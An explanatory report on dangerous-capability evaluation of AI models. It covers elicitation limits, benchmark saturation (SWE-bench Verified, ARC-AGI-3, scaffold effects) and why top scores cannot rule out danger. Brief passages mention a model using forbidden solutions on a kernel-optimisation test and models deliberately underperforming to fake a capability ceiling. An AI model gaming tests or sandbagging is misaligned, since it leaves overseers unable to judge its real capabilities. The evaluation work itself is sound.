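Human experts did better than gpt-oss at debugging protocols, so the test had room for a higher score and the shortfall reflects the fine-tuned model's ability. This team, with this data and this amount of training, did not bring gpt-oss up to expert level, but the result doesn't settle whether anyone else could have. Wallace and colleagues say they might have fallen short of the maximum because their training data was relatively small and covered the relevant skills incompletely, their tools were basic, and more training on factual knowledge might have added something that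 reinforcement learning did not. A final score below a baseline is also weaker evidence of a limit than a score that has stopped rising, because a longer run might have closed the gap.

The researchers did find a plateau with majority voting, in which they had the model answer each multiple-choice biology question many times and took the most common answer. More votes did not improve the score, and they concluded that voting was not an effective way to elicit more from the model.

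A model's score can plateau under voting while much of its capability goes unused. Voting corrects errors that vary from one attempt to the next, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes most of the time. Suppose a model answers half the questions on a test correctly 60% of the time and the other half correctly 40% of the time, and always gives the same wrong answer when it errs. With one answer per question, it scores 50% on average. With very many votes, it gets the first half right and the second half wrong, so it still scores 50%. But a user who could recognise a correct answer would find one among ten attempts more than 99% of the time, even on the harder half.

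In hacking, recognising success is often easy because the attack either works or it doesn't. Wallace and colleagues estimated how far repeated attempts could take gpt-oss on the professional challenges. They used a variant of the best-of-$k$ formula that allows for failures that tend to repeat:

$$1 - (1 - p)^{k^{r}}$$

As before, $p$ is the chance that one attempt succeeds. The added exponent, $r$, is 1 when attempts are independent. It falls below 1 when a model that has failed once is likely to fail again in the same way, so each retry helps less. The fitted curve reached 75% after 367 attempts. The researchers thought a well-resourced attacker might be able to make that many while searching open-source code for flaws in private, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. The same model therefore has a higher ceiling for the first attacker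 than for the second, even if their budgets are equal.

Some of the other cybersecurity failures look like limits of the recipe. The model mismanaged its time, struggled with its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches. A better *scaffold*, the software around a model that runs its tools and keeps track of its work, might have helped. Wallace and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which scaffolds that split a task among sub-agents improved performance. In their own tests, they tried other methods, including training on examples of successful attacks and having the model choose the best of several possible next steps. None raised scores by more than four percentage points or would have brought gpt-oss level with o3. These results make the limit more credible for methods of that kind.

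The zeros on the simulated networks are harder to interpret because of the floor effect. The test left plenty of room for higher scores, but the task was so hard that gpt-oss could have improved considerably without completing it.

The comparison with o3 is more reliable than any estimate of gpt-oss's absolute limit. Most differences in set-up favoured gpt-oss, since the researchers had trained it specifically for these tests, but o3 still did better on most of the tests. The comparison with the other open-weight models is less reliable because the researchers did not fine-tune those models maliciously, and so probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This would make gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was.

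Going from "no better than o3" to "below High" also requires assuming that OpenAI judged o3 correctly and that the tests rank models by how dangerous they are. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that most of their tests are harmless proxies and that the results are noisy. Their evidence supports the claim that, in mid-2025, a skilled and well-funded team could not make gpt-oss clearly better than o3 at these tasks, but it can't establish that no one ever will.

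The same difficulty arises in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which gave models larger token budgets and let them resubmit their answers. The extra computation helped little on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. The paper suggests that the models may have lacked the necessary knowledge, that the automatic judge may have been unable to tell good answers from better ones, or that the scaffold may have suited the task badly. A model that deliberately underperformed could also produce scores that look like a ceiling. The paper tested only one simple scaffold and describes its results as a conservative lower bound on what extra computation can achieve.

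### How a change of scaffold can move the limit

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a test of AI research skill in which the model has to speed up a kernel, a low-level program that does calculations on a chip. The model's best speedup was 190-fold with Anthropic's standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speedup corresponds to about eight hours of human expert work and a 300-fold speedup to about forty, so the experimental scaffold took the model from just under the eight-hour mark to well past the forty-hour mark.

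Anthropic took this as a sign of "capability overhang", meaning that the tools had limited the model's performance. Both figures are best results on a single task, so luck may explain part of the gap. Anthropic also found that the model had used forbidden solutions in two parts of a kernel optimisation test, which is a reason to inspect record scores before treating them as evidence of capability. Even so, treating the 190-fold speedup as the model's limit would have badly underestimated it. Scoring the task only as pass or fail at Anthropic's threshold, a 100-fold speedup, would have hidden the difference because both results pass.

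Coding benchmarks have shown similar gaps. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites an earlier forecasting study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavier elicitation.

A clearer case comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation behind it, scores players on how few actions they need compared with humans. In September 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations to save space. ARC Prize's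 *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

An evaluator who had only the Standard results could have underestimated what the model could do in the other harness, the Provider Adapter. From medium effort upwards, successive increases in effort added 16.2, 4.5 and 3.4 points in the Standard harness, so the evaluator could reasonably have guessed that the model's limit was in the mid-60s. The test had more than 35 points of headroom left, so the evaluator could also have ruled out a test ceiling. But Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness,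 as TNW noted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The best Provider Adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run.

The reason is probably that the Standard harness discards the model's earlier work. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined this problem in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of the game grew long enough, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than its score, but ARC Prize's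 own tests of Astra also suggest that the harness lowers scores.

Both of Astra's scores are valid. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to find out how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading, but news outlets including TNW compared Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter with Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness.

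ARC-AGI-3 does not test for danger, but the choice between harnesses would matter in a test that did. A rule-out should be based on the best set-up available to an attacker, and here the better harness needed no special skill. OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and in its coding product, Codex. If evaluators had used only the common harness, they would have underestimated what ordinary customers could get from the model. Because the Provider Adapter scores are all close to 100%, they give only a lower bound on Astra's ability at this kind of game.

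### Limits across a population of models

Researchers can also look for a limit by examining many models at once. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ask what score a developer can expect from a given amount of computation in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. They used about 5,000 existing model results and more than 2,000 new ones from six benchmarks. For each benchmark they estimated a "capability boundary", the 98th-percentile score among finished models trained with a given amount of computation. They chose a high percentile because the best scores often come from outliers.

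The boundary follows an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

$$q(z) = y_0 + \frac{L}{1 + e^{-(u + vz)}}$$

The variable $z$ is the logarithm of the computation used in pre-training. The boundary starts near $y_0$ for small models and levels off at $y_0 + L$ for large ones. The parameters $u$ and $v$ determine where it rises and how steeply. Zhang and colleagues fitted the boundary to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. The share of new models below it differed from the intended 98% by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that did not depend on computation.

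The curve's formula levels off whatever the data, and the researchers capped it at 100% because no score can be higher, so its flat top is not evidence of a capability ceiling. A boundary that flattens near the top may reflect the benchmark's ceiling. Checking whether the boundary stays in the same place as developers find better methods is more informative.

The old boundary mostly held on four of the six benchmarks, which test various kinds of knowledge and reasoning. The share of later models below it stayed within two percentage points of the target. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, newer models exceeded the old boundary more often than expected, so developers were getting better results from the same amount of computation. The same happened to a lesser extent on a test of following instructions. Zhang and colleagues then tested about 2,400 further models, released between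 April 2024 and March 2026, and again found the main exceptions in mathematics. A developer who had treated the early mathematics boundary as a permanent limit would have been wrong within months.

Whether a limit looks stable also depends on what the researchers hold fixed. In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues estimated the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Between the earliest and latest dates in the data, the boundary rose from 3% to 94% in mathematics and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a test of specialist knowledge and one of the four benchmarks with a stable boundary in the main analysis. This is probably because developers now use more computation to train models of that size. The limit for a given amount of computation can therefore stay the same while the limit for a given size rises.

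None of these boundaries is the limit of an individual model. Suppose 100 models used the same amount of computation, and 98 of them score 60% or less while the other two score 68% and 75%. The boundary is about 60%. An evaluator who treated it as the best model's limit would be at least 15 points too low, because that model scores 75% before anyone has tried to adapt it. The boundary is no more reliable for a model that scores 40%. Fine-tuning might raise that model to 60%, but it might not if the other models owe their scores to better pre-training data, which an attacker with a modest budget could not replace.

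The models in the population also reflect their developers' goals. Most people who fine-tune and publish a model want it to be useful, and few spend millions of dollars to make it as good as possible at one dangerous task. An attacker who did so might take an ordinary model above the boundary. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the true boundary could be higher than their estimate if the data underrepresents a family of models or a training method that does consistently better. They also acknowledge that a new kind of training could raise the boundary without more computation.

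## How to tell a test ceiling from a capability ceiling

To find out why a score has stopped rising, evaluators need evidence that distinguishes the two explanations. If the test is too easy to measure further improvement, a better model should still score higher on harder items or solve the old ones with less effort, and most of its remaining failures should come from flaws in the test. If the model has stopped improving, its score should be flat on harder items too, and its failures should be real mistakes on sound items. Evaluators can use five checks to detect these differences. The order matters because the later results are hard to interpret without the earlier ones.

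### The checks in order

Evaluators should start by locating the test's real ceiling, though they can usually only estimate a range for it. If any model has ever passed an item, the item is probably passable, so the share of such items gives a rough lower bound. The share left after removing items that nobody could pass honestly, such as those with a wrong answer key, gives an upper bound. A model that scores 91% on a test whose ceiling lies between 94% and 96% has very little room to improve, so a flat score there is weak evidence about the model. The lower bound can be too high if a model passed an item by luck or from memory, and the upper bound can be too low if reviewers call an item impossible when it is only hard. Running the official solutions through the grader will expose a broken grader, but it doesn't show that someone who had never seen those solutions could pass.

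Reviewers then audit the remaining failures to decide whether each came from a faulty test, a limit on time, tokens or tools, or a mistake by the model. If a model fails 20 of 100 tasks and 16 of those tasks are broken, it is four points below the ceiling. If it made real mistakes on 16 of them, the test has plenty of headroom, and a flat score is decent evidence that the model isn't improving. An audit of failures alone finds tests that are too strict but misses tests that are too lenient, because a lenient test records failures as passes. Reviewers may also be quicker to blame a test when they know a strong model failed it. Mixing in some items the model passed, without telling the reviewers which they are, reduces both problems.

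The most informative check is usually to run the same checkpoints on harder items that test the same skill. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model, for example after each round of fine-tuning. If scores on the harder items rise while the old score stays flat, the old test was at its ceiling. If both are flat, and the model passes some of the harder items but not others, it has probably stopped improving under the method used to produce the checkpoints. A score near zero on the harder items supports neither conclusion, because items that are too hard can also hide improvement (the floor effect).

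Both tests have to use the same checkpoints. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6, it ran several checkpoints from training and counted the highest score any of them reached, because some were stronger in biology and others in hacking or autonomous work. This guards against underestimating danger, but a curve assembled from different checkpoints can't show whether one line of training is still helping.

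Evaluators can also vary the tools and computation available to the model. If a longer time limit raises the score, the old limit was part of the ceiling. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic initially withheld from the public, scored 82% under the standard limits. It scored 92.1% after Anthropic corrected some faulty tasks and raised the time limit to four hours, about four times the usual one. With the same changes, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 68.3% to 75.3%. Because Anthropic made both changes together, it is unclear how much each contributed.

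A flat result from this check is easy to misread, because a setting meant to add computation may not add any. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about the same on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles at every level of reasoning effort. According to Anthropic, this was because the model used up the available reasoning tokens at every level. Since the amount of reasoning barely changed, the scores don't show how well the model would have done with a larger token allowance.

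Finally, evaluators can compare the speed, cost and reliability with which the checkpoints solve the items they all pass. This takes almost no extra work if the team has kept its logs. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, and Anthropic considers it close to saturation with Anthropic's search tools. Mythos Preview scored modestly higher than Opus 4.6 (86.9% versus 83.7%), but it used 226,000 tokens per task, while Opus used 1.11 million.

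A model can also save tokens by remembering the answer. Without tools or extended reasoning, Mythos answered 24.0% of the BrowseComp questions correctly, though in some cases it worked the answer out at length. Counting only short responses gives 15.1%, which Anthropic thinks is a better upper bound on memorisation. Even if Mythos had used no tokens on that share of the questions, its average token use would have fallen by only about 15%, unless those questions normally take unusually many tokens. Memory therefore probably explains little of the nearly fivefold saving.

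Wall-clock speed is less reliable, because it also depends on the computers that run the model. And better efficiency doesn't prove that a model can do anything new. Fine-tuning may have taught it to use its tools more neatly, so that it passes on the first attempt instead of the third, without making it able to do any harder tasks.

### One adaptation curve on two tests

Suppose a team fine-tunes a model in six rounds and saves a checkpoint after each. It has an easy set of items with difficulty 0, of which 4% are broken, so the test ceiling is 96%. It also has a hard set with difficulty 5 and no broken items. If every working item has a discrimination of 1, the item response formula gives these expected scores for a model of ability $\theta$:

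$$\text{easy} = \frac{0.96}{1 + e^{-\theta}}, \qquad \text{hard} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - 5)}}$$

In one case, fine-tuning raises the model's ability by one point each round, from 1 to 6. In the other, ability rises to 3 and stops there.

| Round | Easy set, ability keeps rising | Hard set, ability keeps rising | Easy set, ability stops at 3 | Hard set, ability stops at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
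| 1 | 70% | 2% | 70% | 2% |
| 2 | 85% | 5% | 85% | 5% |
| 3 | 91% | 12% | 91% | 12% |
| 4 | 94% | 27% | 91% | 12% |
| 5 | 95% | 50% | 91% | 12% |
| 6 | 96% | 73% | 91% | 12% |

A team with only the easy set would have trouble telling the two cases apart. The improving model's score on that set rises by about four points between rounds 3 and 6. If the set has 100 items, the standard error of that difference is about three and a half points, so the team could easily attribute the rise to chance. On the hard set, the same checkpoints score 12% and 73%.

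If the team followed the rule of adapting until the score stops improving, it might stop at round 4 and report a model that solves 27% of the hard tasks, although two more rounds of the same training would have produced one that solves 73%. If ability had really stopped at 3, the score on the hard set would have stayed at 12%, with 88 points of headroom, and the team would have good grounds for saying that this kind of fine-tuning had stopped working.

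The hard set alone would have misled the team, though, and they might have given up after round 2. Its score rises by only three points between the first two rounds, about as much as chance would produce on 100 items, while the easy set's score rises by 15. The team needs both sets, and preferably some items of intermediate difficulty.

### SWE-bench Verified

Real tests rarely come with a known ceiling or a second set of items that measures exactly the same skill. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems, shows how much harder the diagnosis is without them. Each problem is based on a resolved issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given the issue text and the code from before the fix, and the change it writes must pass a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) linked the benchmark to the company's safety framework, which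 at the time treated the ability to complete software engineering tasks autonomously as a key part of its Medium risk level for model autonomy.

By early 2026 the top scores were within one percentage point of each other. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, 80.8% for its successor Opus 4.6, and 80.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Prompting Opus 4.6 to use its tools more than 100 times and write its own tests raised its score only to 81.4%, or about three more problems solved.

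The models were still improving in general. Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, and Opus 4.6 scored 68.8%. But ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles, and a model can get much better at those without getting better at repairing software. The gains were smaller on tests closer to SWE-bench. Scores rose from 59.8% to 65.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and from 26.9% to 34.9% on OpenRCA, which tests whether a model can find the cause of failures in large computer systems. These results make it unlikely that coding ability had completely stopped improving, but Opus 4.6 may have been only slightly better at coding than Opus 4.5.

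Faulty problems can limit how high a score can go. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82. In about 49 of these, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution need not have. In about 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention, and the remaining 7 or so had other faults. In one problem, the hidden tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description didn't give, so a working solution that used another name would fail.

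It made sense to audit only the problems that o3 struggled with, because a problem o3 solves consistently can be passed and so doesn't lower the ceiling. If the tests in those 82 problems rejected every correct solution, 418 problems would remain and the ceiling would be about 84%. Opus 4.6 had solved about 404, so it could have solved only about 14 more, and the plateau would have been mostly a test ceiling.

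There were already signs that 84% was not a firm limit. OpenAI described the faulty problems as extremely difficult or impossible, so some may be solvable. Each one also comes with a human programmer's fix that passes the tests, so a model that knew or guessed the right details could in principle score 100%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had earlier described the benchmark's error rate as relatively low. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggested that OpenAI might have a strategic reason to discredit a benchmark that could make its rivals look good, although OpenAI published examples that others can inspect.

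The clearest sign was that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 of the tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. If those 31 are among the 82 faulty problems and count toward the model's 80.0% score, GPT-5.2 solved about 369 of the 418 sound problems, or 88%, and failed 49 that it could fairly have been expected to solve. Subtracting its score from the supposed ceiling would give only 18 problems left to solve. A model can therefore have more room to improve than the gap between its score and the ceiling, if some of its passes come from items that should have been out of reach.

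### What a score of 93.9% shows

Anthropic later reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, or about 470 problems. Even if Mythos solved every sound problem, it must also have passed more than 50 of the 82 faulty ones. The assumption behind the 84% ceiling was wrong, at least for this model. The model may have remembered the answers, the tests may have been too lenient, or the model may have become much better at coding.

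Models may well have memorized some of the answers, because the problems and their fixes are public. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different developers about each problem, for up to 15 turns. For some problems, all three could reproduce an official fix or specific wording from the description. While solving one of the almost impossible tasks, GPT-5.2 recalled that a version of the Django web framework had introduced a parameter called `edit_only`, which the hidden tests required even though the description didn't.

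To check whether memory explained the result, Anthropic had a version of Claude compare every solution with the official one and estimate the probability that the model had memorised it. A simpler program looked for copied comments. If either method flagged any attempt by any model, Anthropic treated the problem as suspect. It then recalculated the scores without the suspect problems at every level of strictness. At its reference setting, which removed between 8% and 15% of each benchmark, Mythos's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The lead on SWE-bench Verified had been 13.1 points, so at least 9.6 points remained.

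This makes it unlikely that copying accounts for most of the gain, but the method only detects solutions that resemble the official one. A model that remembered just the name of a parameter could write the rest of the code itself, pass a faulty test and go undetected. Anthropic also found that as it added the suspect problems back into the calculation, Mythos's pass rate held steady while the rates of the two older models fell. The company says this is consistent with Mythos having memorised some of the harder problems.

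Lenient tests can't explain much of the score above 84%, because the extra passes had to come mainly from problems whose tests were too strict. But lenient tests do make a pass weaker evidence that a model solved the problem. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review solutions that had passed the automatic grader. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected many of these solutions. Some of the rejected solutions may still have fixed the problem, because maintainers can also reject a change for poor style.

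The total scores don't prove that Mythos was better than Opus 4.6 at the sound problems. If Mythos passed all 82 faulty problems, it solved about 388 of the 418 sound ones, or 93%. Opus 4.6 passed 404 problems in total, and if all of those were sound, it solved 97% of the sound ones. This combination is very unlikely, but ruling it out would require separate results for the sound problems.

Other tests give stronger evidence of a real gain. On SWE-bench Pro, which requires larger changes across several files, Opus 4.6 scored 53.4% and Mythos 77.8%. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after Anthropic finished collecting training data for Mythos, Opus scored 42.3% and Mythos 97.6%. Two of the three AI judges were Anthropic models, but the third, from Google, found no fault in 58 of the 60 solutions.

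SWE-bench Pro also has faults. OpenAI recommended it to replace SWE-bench Verified, then withdrew the recommendation after an audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an AI-assisted review judged 200 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 to be broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers said the main fault was tests that checked too little, which can let a wrong solution pass. The other faults mostly make a task harder to pass than it should be. If every task with one of those other faults were impossible, the ceiling would be about 75%, yet the best model had reached 80.3%. An evaluator who uses a harder test to resolve a question about an easier one may also have to find the harder test's ceiling.

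The flat result between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 was weak evidence about either model. The field had not reached a capability ceiling at 81%, and higher scores were still possible, though a model could earn some of the remaining points only by guessing or remembering what the hidden tests required. Part of the plateau came from how people ran the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that better scaffolding, computing environments and token limits in Epoch's version of the benchmark raised models' scores significantly in February 2026.

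Mythos was probably a real advance in coding, but the jump to 93.9% is a poor measure of its size. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* converted the scores into the length of task that a model can complete half the time. The rise from 80.8% to 93.9% increased the estimate from 6 hours to 34.4 hours. The commenter had never published the method because the benchmark seemed to level off at an unknown point well below 100%, so the estimates "could really be anything". An independent analysis, *How good is Mythos?*, compared the model with the trend on many benchmarks and found it a month or two ahead on average, and about three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro.

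### Reading how models solved the easy items

Harder items take time to write, and an evaluator may have only a saturated test and the transcripts, the full records of how models solved it. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* found that an AI judge can recover some differences in ability from correct solutions alone. The researchers predicted the ability of eight models from one half-year, using models from the previous half-year, usually eight, as references. For each prediction they sampled up to 100 easy items. The benchmarks included 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified and two sets of hacking challenges.

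The judge saw each pair of solutions in both orders, because judges can favour whichever solution they read first. The researchers then had to translate its preferences into a difference in ability. They did this with pairs of reference models, whose abilities they already knew, by fitting

$$\ell = k(\theta_A - \theta_B)$$

Here $\ell$ is the logarithm of the odds that the judge prefers model A to model B, and $k$ measures how sensitive the judge is to differences in ability. For a new model $m$ and a reference model $r$, the estimate is

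$$\hat{\theta}_m = \theta_r + \frac{\ell}{k}$$

If the judge prefers the new model 73% of the time, $\ell$ is about 1. With a $k$ of 0.5, the new model would be two points more capable than the reference. The final estimate is a weighted average over the reference models and benchmarks, pulled slightly towards the average of the reference models.

Across all the newer models and four subjects, these comparisons had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that assigned every model its predecessors' average. The researchers also tried having a judge rate one transcript at a time, converting the text into numerical embeddings, and counting features such as length and expressions of doubt. These methods had errors between 0.86 and 1.01, and none reliably beat the baseline once the researchers accounted for uncertainty in the predictions.

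The 5.3-fold improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because the baseline assumes no progress from one half-year to the next. A forecast that extended the recent trend would have been harder to beat. The squared error of 0.26 corresponds to a typical error of about half a point of ability. In coding, where the method did best, the typical error for the newest group was about a third of a point, but the strongest and weakest models in that group were only about one point apart. The method is therefore better at showing that a new generation has overtaken an old one than at ranking models of similar ability.

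The researchers removed parts of the transcripts to find out where the information was. No single third of a transcript was essential in mathematics or coding. In cybersecurity the last third mattered most and was the only third that beat the baseline by itself. Hiding the model's reasoning roughly tripled or quadrupled the error in coding, cybersecurity and science. Hiding its use of tools quadrupled the error in cybersecurity, from 0.20 to 0.79, but made no difference in coding. The models' messages to the user hardly mattered in any subject.

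This is awkward for outside evaluators, because developers of closed models usually hide the reasoning. The method still worked to some extent when reasoning was hidden for every model. The comparisons beat the baseline for all six closed models tested on coding, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Cost isn't a major obstacle either, since judging a group of eight models in one subject cost between $55 and $105, far less than a team of experts would charge to write a new benchmark.

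The method failed badly when the first reasoning models appeared in early 2025. In mathematics, the squared error was 0.24 for three new models of the older type and 6.20 for five reasoning models. The judges underestimated all five by 2.1 to 3.0 points. Removing the reasoning text reduced the error only to 3.37, so the unfamiliar length of the transcripts did not explain all of it. The judges had learned how writing related to capability in one kind of model, and that relationship changed when developers started training models differently. This failure is especially serious for a dangerous-capability test, because new kinds of models are the most likely to be far more capable than their predecessors, and the error made these models look safer than they were.

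The advantage also shrank when the researchers defined saturation more strictly. In the main experiment, an item counted as easy if the three strongest reference models had solved it, even if weaker models failed it. When the researchers kept only items that every model had solved, the error of the comparisons rose from 19% to 49% of the baseline. In science it was 118%, so the judge was no better than the average of the predecessors. The stricter rule also changed the set of harder items used to measure ability, which makes the figures less directly comparable. But a badly saturated test is more like the stricter condition, where the method still clearly helped only in coding and cybersecurity.

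A judge may also reward the appearance of skill. In one physics question about the energy levels of a quantum system, the judge preferred GLM-5.2, which was the stronger model, because it had written out a proof, but the judge didn't mention that the proof contained an error. Fine-tuning a model to explain itself more fully could therefore raise its estimated ability without improving its real ability. Adding more items doesn't always correct such a bias, and in at least one case it made the predictions worse.

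### Cases that the checks cannot settle

A harder set may measure a different skill. Suppose the easy set asks a model to break into one program at a time, and the hard set asks it to take over a network of ten machines. A model may get much better at breaking into programs but keep losing track of where it is in the network. Its scores would stay flat on both sets, on the easy one because it was already near the maximum and on the hard one because it can't plan. An evaluator would wrongly conclude that its hacking ability had reached a limit. The evaluator could also make the opposite error, if training improves the model's planning and the evaluator credits it with better break-ins.

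Evaluators can look for this problem by checking whether models that do well on one set also do well on the other. But the models they care about most all score near the ceiling of the easy set, so their order there is mostly noise. Evaluators can therefore establish agreement between the sets only for weaker models, and it may not hold for the strongest. Scoring each stage of the hard tasks separately would help find the step that limits a model, provided the stage scores aren't also near their ceiling.

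Comparing transcripts doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, transcripts from coding and cybersecurity predicted ability in mathematics and science about as well as transcripts from those subjects did. The judge was apparently measuring general capability, which helps with tracking progress but could hide a change in one dangerous skill.

There may also be a gap in difficulty between the easy and hard tests. In the worked example, suppose the hard items had a difficulty of 10 instead of 5. As the model's ability rose from 4 to 6, its easy score would go from 94% to 96% and its hard score from 0.2% to 1.8%. Both curves would look flat, although the model's odds of solving any working item would have risen more than sevenfold. Evaluators would need items of intermediate difficulty to detect the improvement.

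Sometimes both explanations are partly true. Opus 4.6 may have been only slightly better than Opus 4.5 at repairing software, and the benchmark may have captured only part of that improvement. In that case, neither explanation alone accounts for the plateau, and evaluators would do better to estimate how large an improvement the test could have missed.

A model that deliberately held back would be even harder to diagnose. If it made plausible mistakes on sound items, scored consistently on harder ones and did no better with extra computation, every check would point to a capability ceiling.

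## Why a top score cannot rule a danger out

When a model reaches a test's ceiling, its developer still has to decide how closely to guard it. The developer would like a rule-out, and the argument for one has four premises:

1. The dangerous task requires a certain skill.
2. The test measures that skill, so a model with enough of it would score above a known mark.
3. The evaluators brought out the model's best performance.
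4. The model scored below the mark.

If all of these are true, the model has too little of the skill to carry out the dangerous task, so it is below the threshold. Similarly, someone who can't swim one length of a pool can't swim across a lake, so a lifeguard can keep weak swimmers out of the lake without testing them there.

The argument for ruling a danger out depends on the model failing the test, so it no longer works when the model gets a top score. A top score doesn't show that the model is dangerous either. Someone who easily swims a length of a pool may or may not be able to cross a lake, and watching them swim another length won't settle the question. To infer danger from a top score, the developer would need to know that the tested skill is enough for the harmful task, not just necessary for it. Evaluators rarely know this, because a good rule-out test is easier than the real task.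 Failing an easy test is strong evidence that a model can't do a harder task, but models will also reach the top of an easy test well before they can do the harm.

A low score can mislead too. A model might not need the tested skill to do harm, for instance if it can break into a company through a flaw that somebody else has published. Or the evaluators might have elicited the skill badly. But a low score at least gives the developer an argument that others can check.

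### What a maximum score does to the probability

Suppose a developer thinks, before any testing, that a new model has a 20% chance of being above the danger threshold. Suppose also that 95% of dangerous models would get the maximum score on a test, compared with 10% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous, and 10 of those would miss the maximum. Of the 800 harmless models, 720 would miss it. If the new model misses the maximum, the chance that it is dangerous is 10 in 730, or about 1.4%, which most people would consider low enough to rule the danger out.

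Now suppose that models improve until 90% of the harmless ones also get full marks. Then 190 dangerous models and 720 harmless ones get full marks, so a model with full marks has a 190 in 910 chance of being dangerous, or about 21%. The developer has learned almost nothing from the test.

The general formula is

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{maximum}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1 - \pi)h}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability before the test, $d$ is the share of dangerous models that reach the maximum, and $h$ is the share of harmless models that do. The table adds a case in which weak elicitation makes more of the dangerous models miss the maximum.

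| Test | Dangerous models at the maximum | Harmless models at the maximum | Chance of danger after a lower score | Chance of danger after a maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsaturated | 95% | 10% | 1.4% | 70% |
| Unsaturated, weak elicitation | 70% | 10% | 7.7% | 64% |
| Saturated | 95% | 90% | 11% | 21% |

A maximum score on the unsaturated test is alarming, because few harmless models get one. On the saturated test, nearly all harmless models get the maximum, so a maximum score is very weak evidence of danger, and a lower score is much less reassuring than on the unsaturated test. Weak elicitation makes a lower score more than five times as risky to rely on, even when the test is unsaturated.

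Evaluators can't measure $d$, the share of dangerous models that get full marks, because nobody has a collection of dangerous models to test. The share of harmless models that get full marks is easier to estimate, because evaluators can test older models that people have used widely without serious harm. If most of those get full marks, the test can no longer separate harmless models from dangerous ones.

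The starting probability shouldn't stay at 20% either. Tests saturate because models become more capable, and a more capable model is more likely to be above the threshold. If the developer starts from 40%, a maximum score on the saturated test raises the probability only to 41%, so the final estimate depends almost entirely on what the developer already believed.

### Small gains over many steps

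Even a small improvement that a saturated test misses can matter. A serious attack or a research project consists of many steps, and a small gain at each step, such as a rise from 95% to 99% on short tasks, can add up to a large gain overall.

Suppose an attack has 32 steps and fails if any step fails. If the model succeeds at each step independently with probability $p$, it completes the attack with probability $p^{32}$.

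| Reliability per step | Expected score on 100 one-step items | Success over 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95.0 | 19.4% |
| 99% | 99.0 | 72.5% |
| 99.9% | 99.9 | 96.8% |

The most and least reliable models are less than five points apart on the short test and 77 points apart on the attack. Evaluators would need to give each model about 540 one-step items to separate 99% from 99.9% by two standard errors, and a few items with wrong answer keys would spoil the comparison. A model may also be dangerous without being completely reliable. Gekker and colleagues set their danger threshold at one success in ten, which a model can reach over 32 steps with only about 93% reliability per step.

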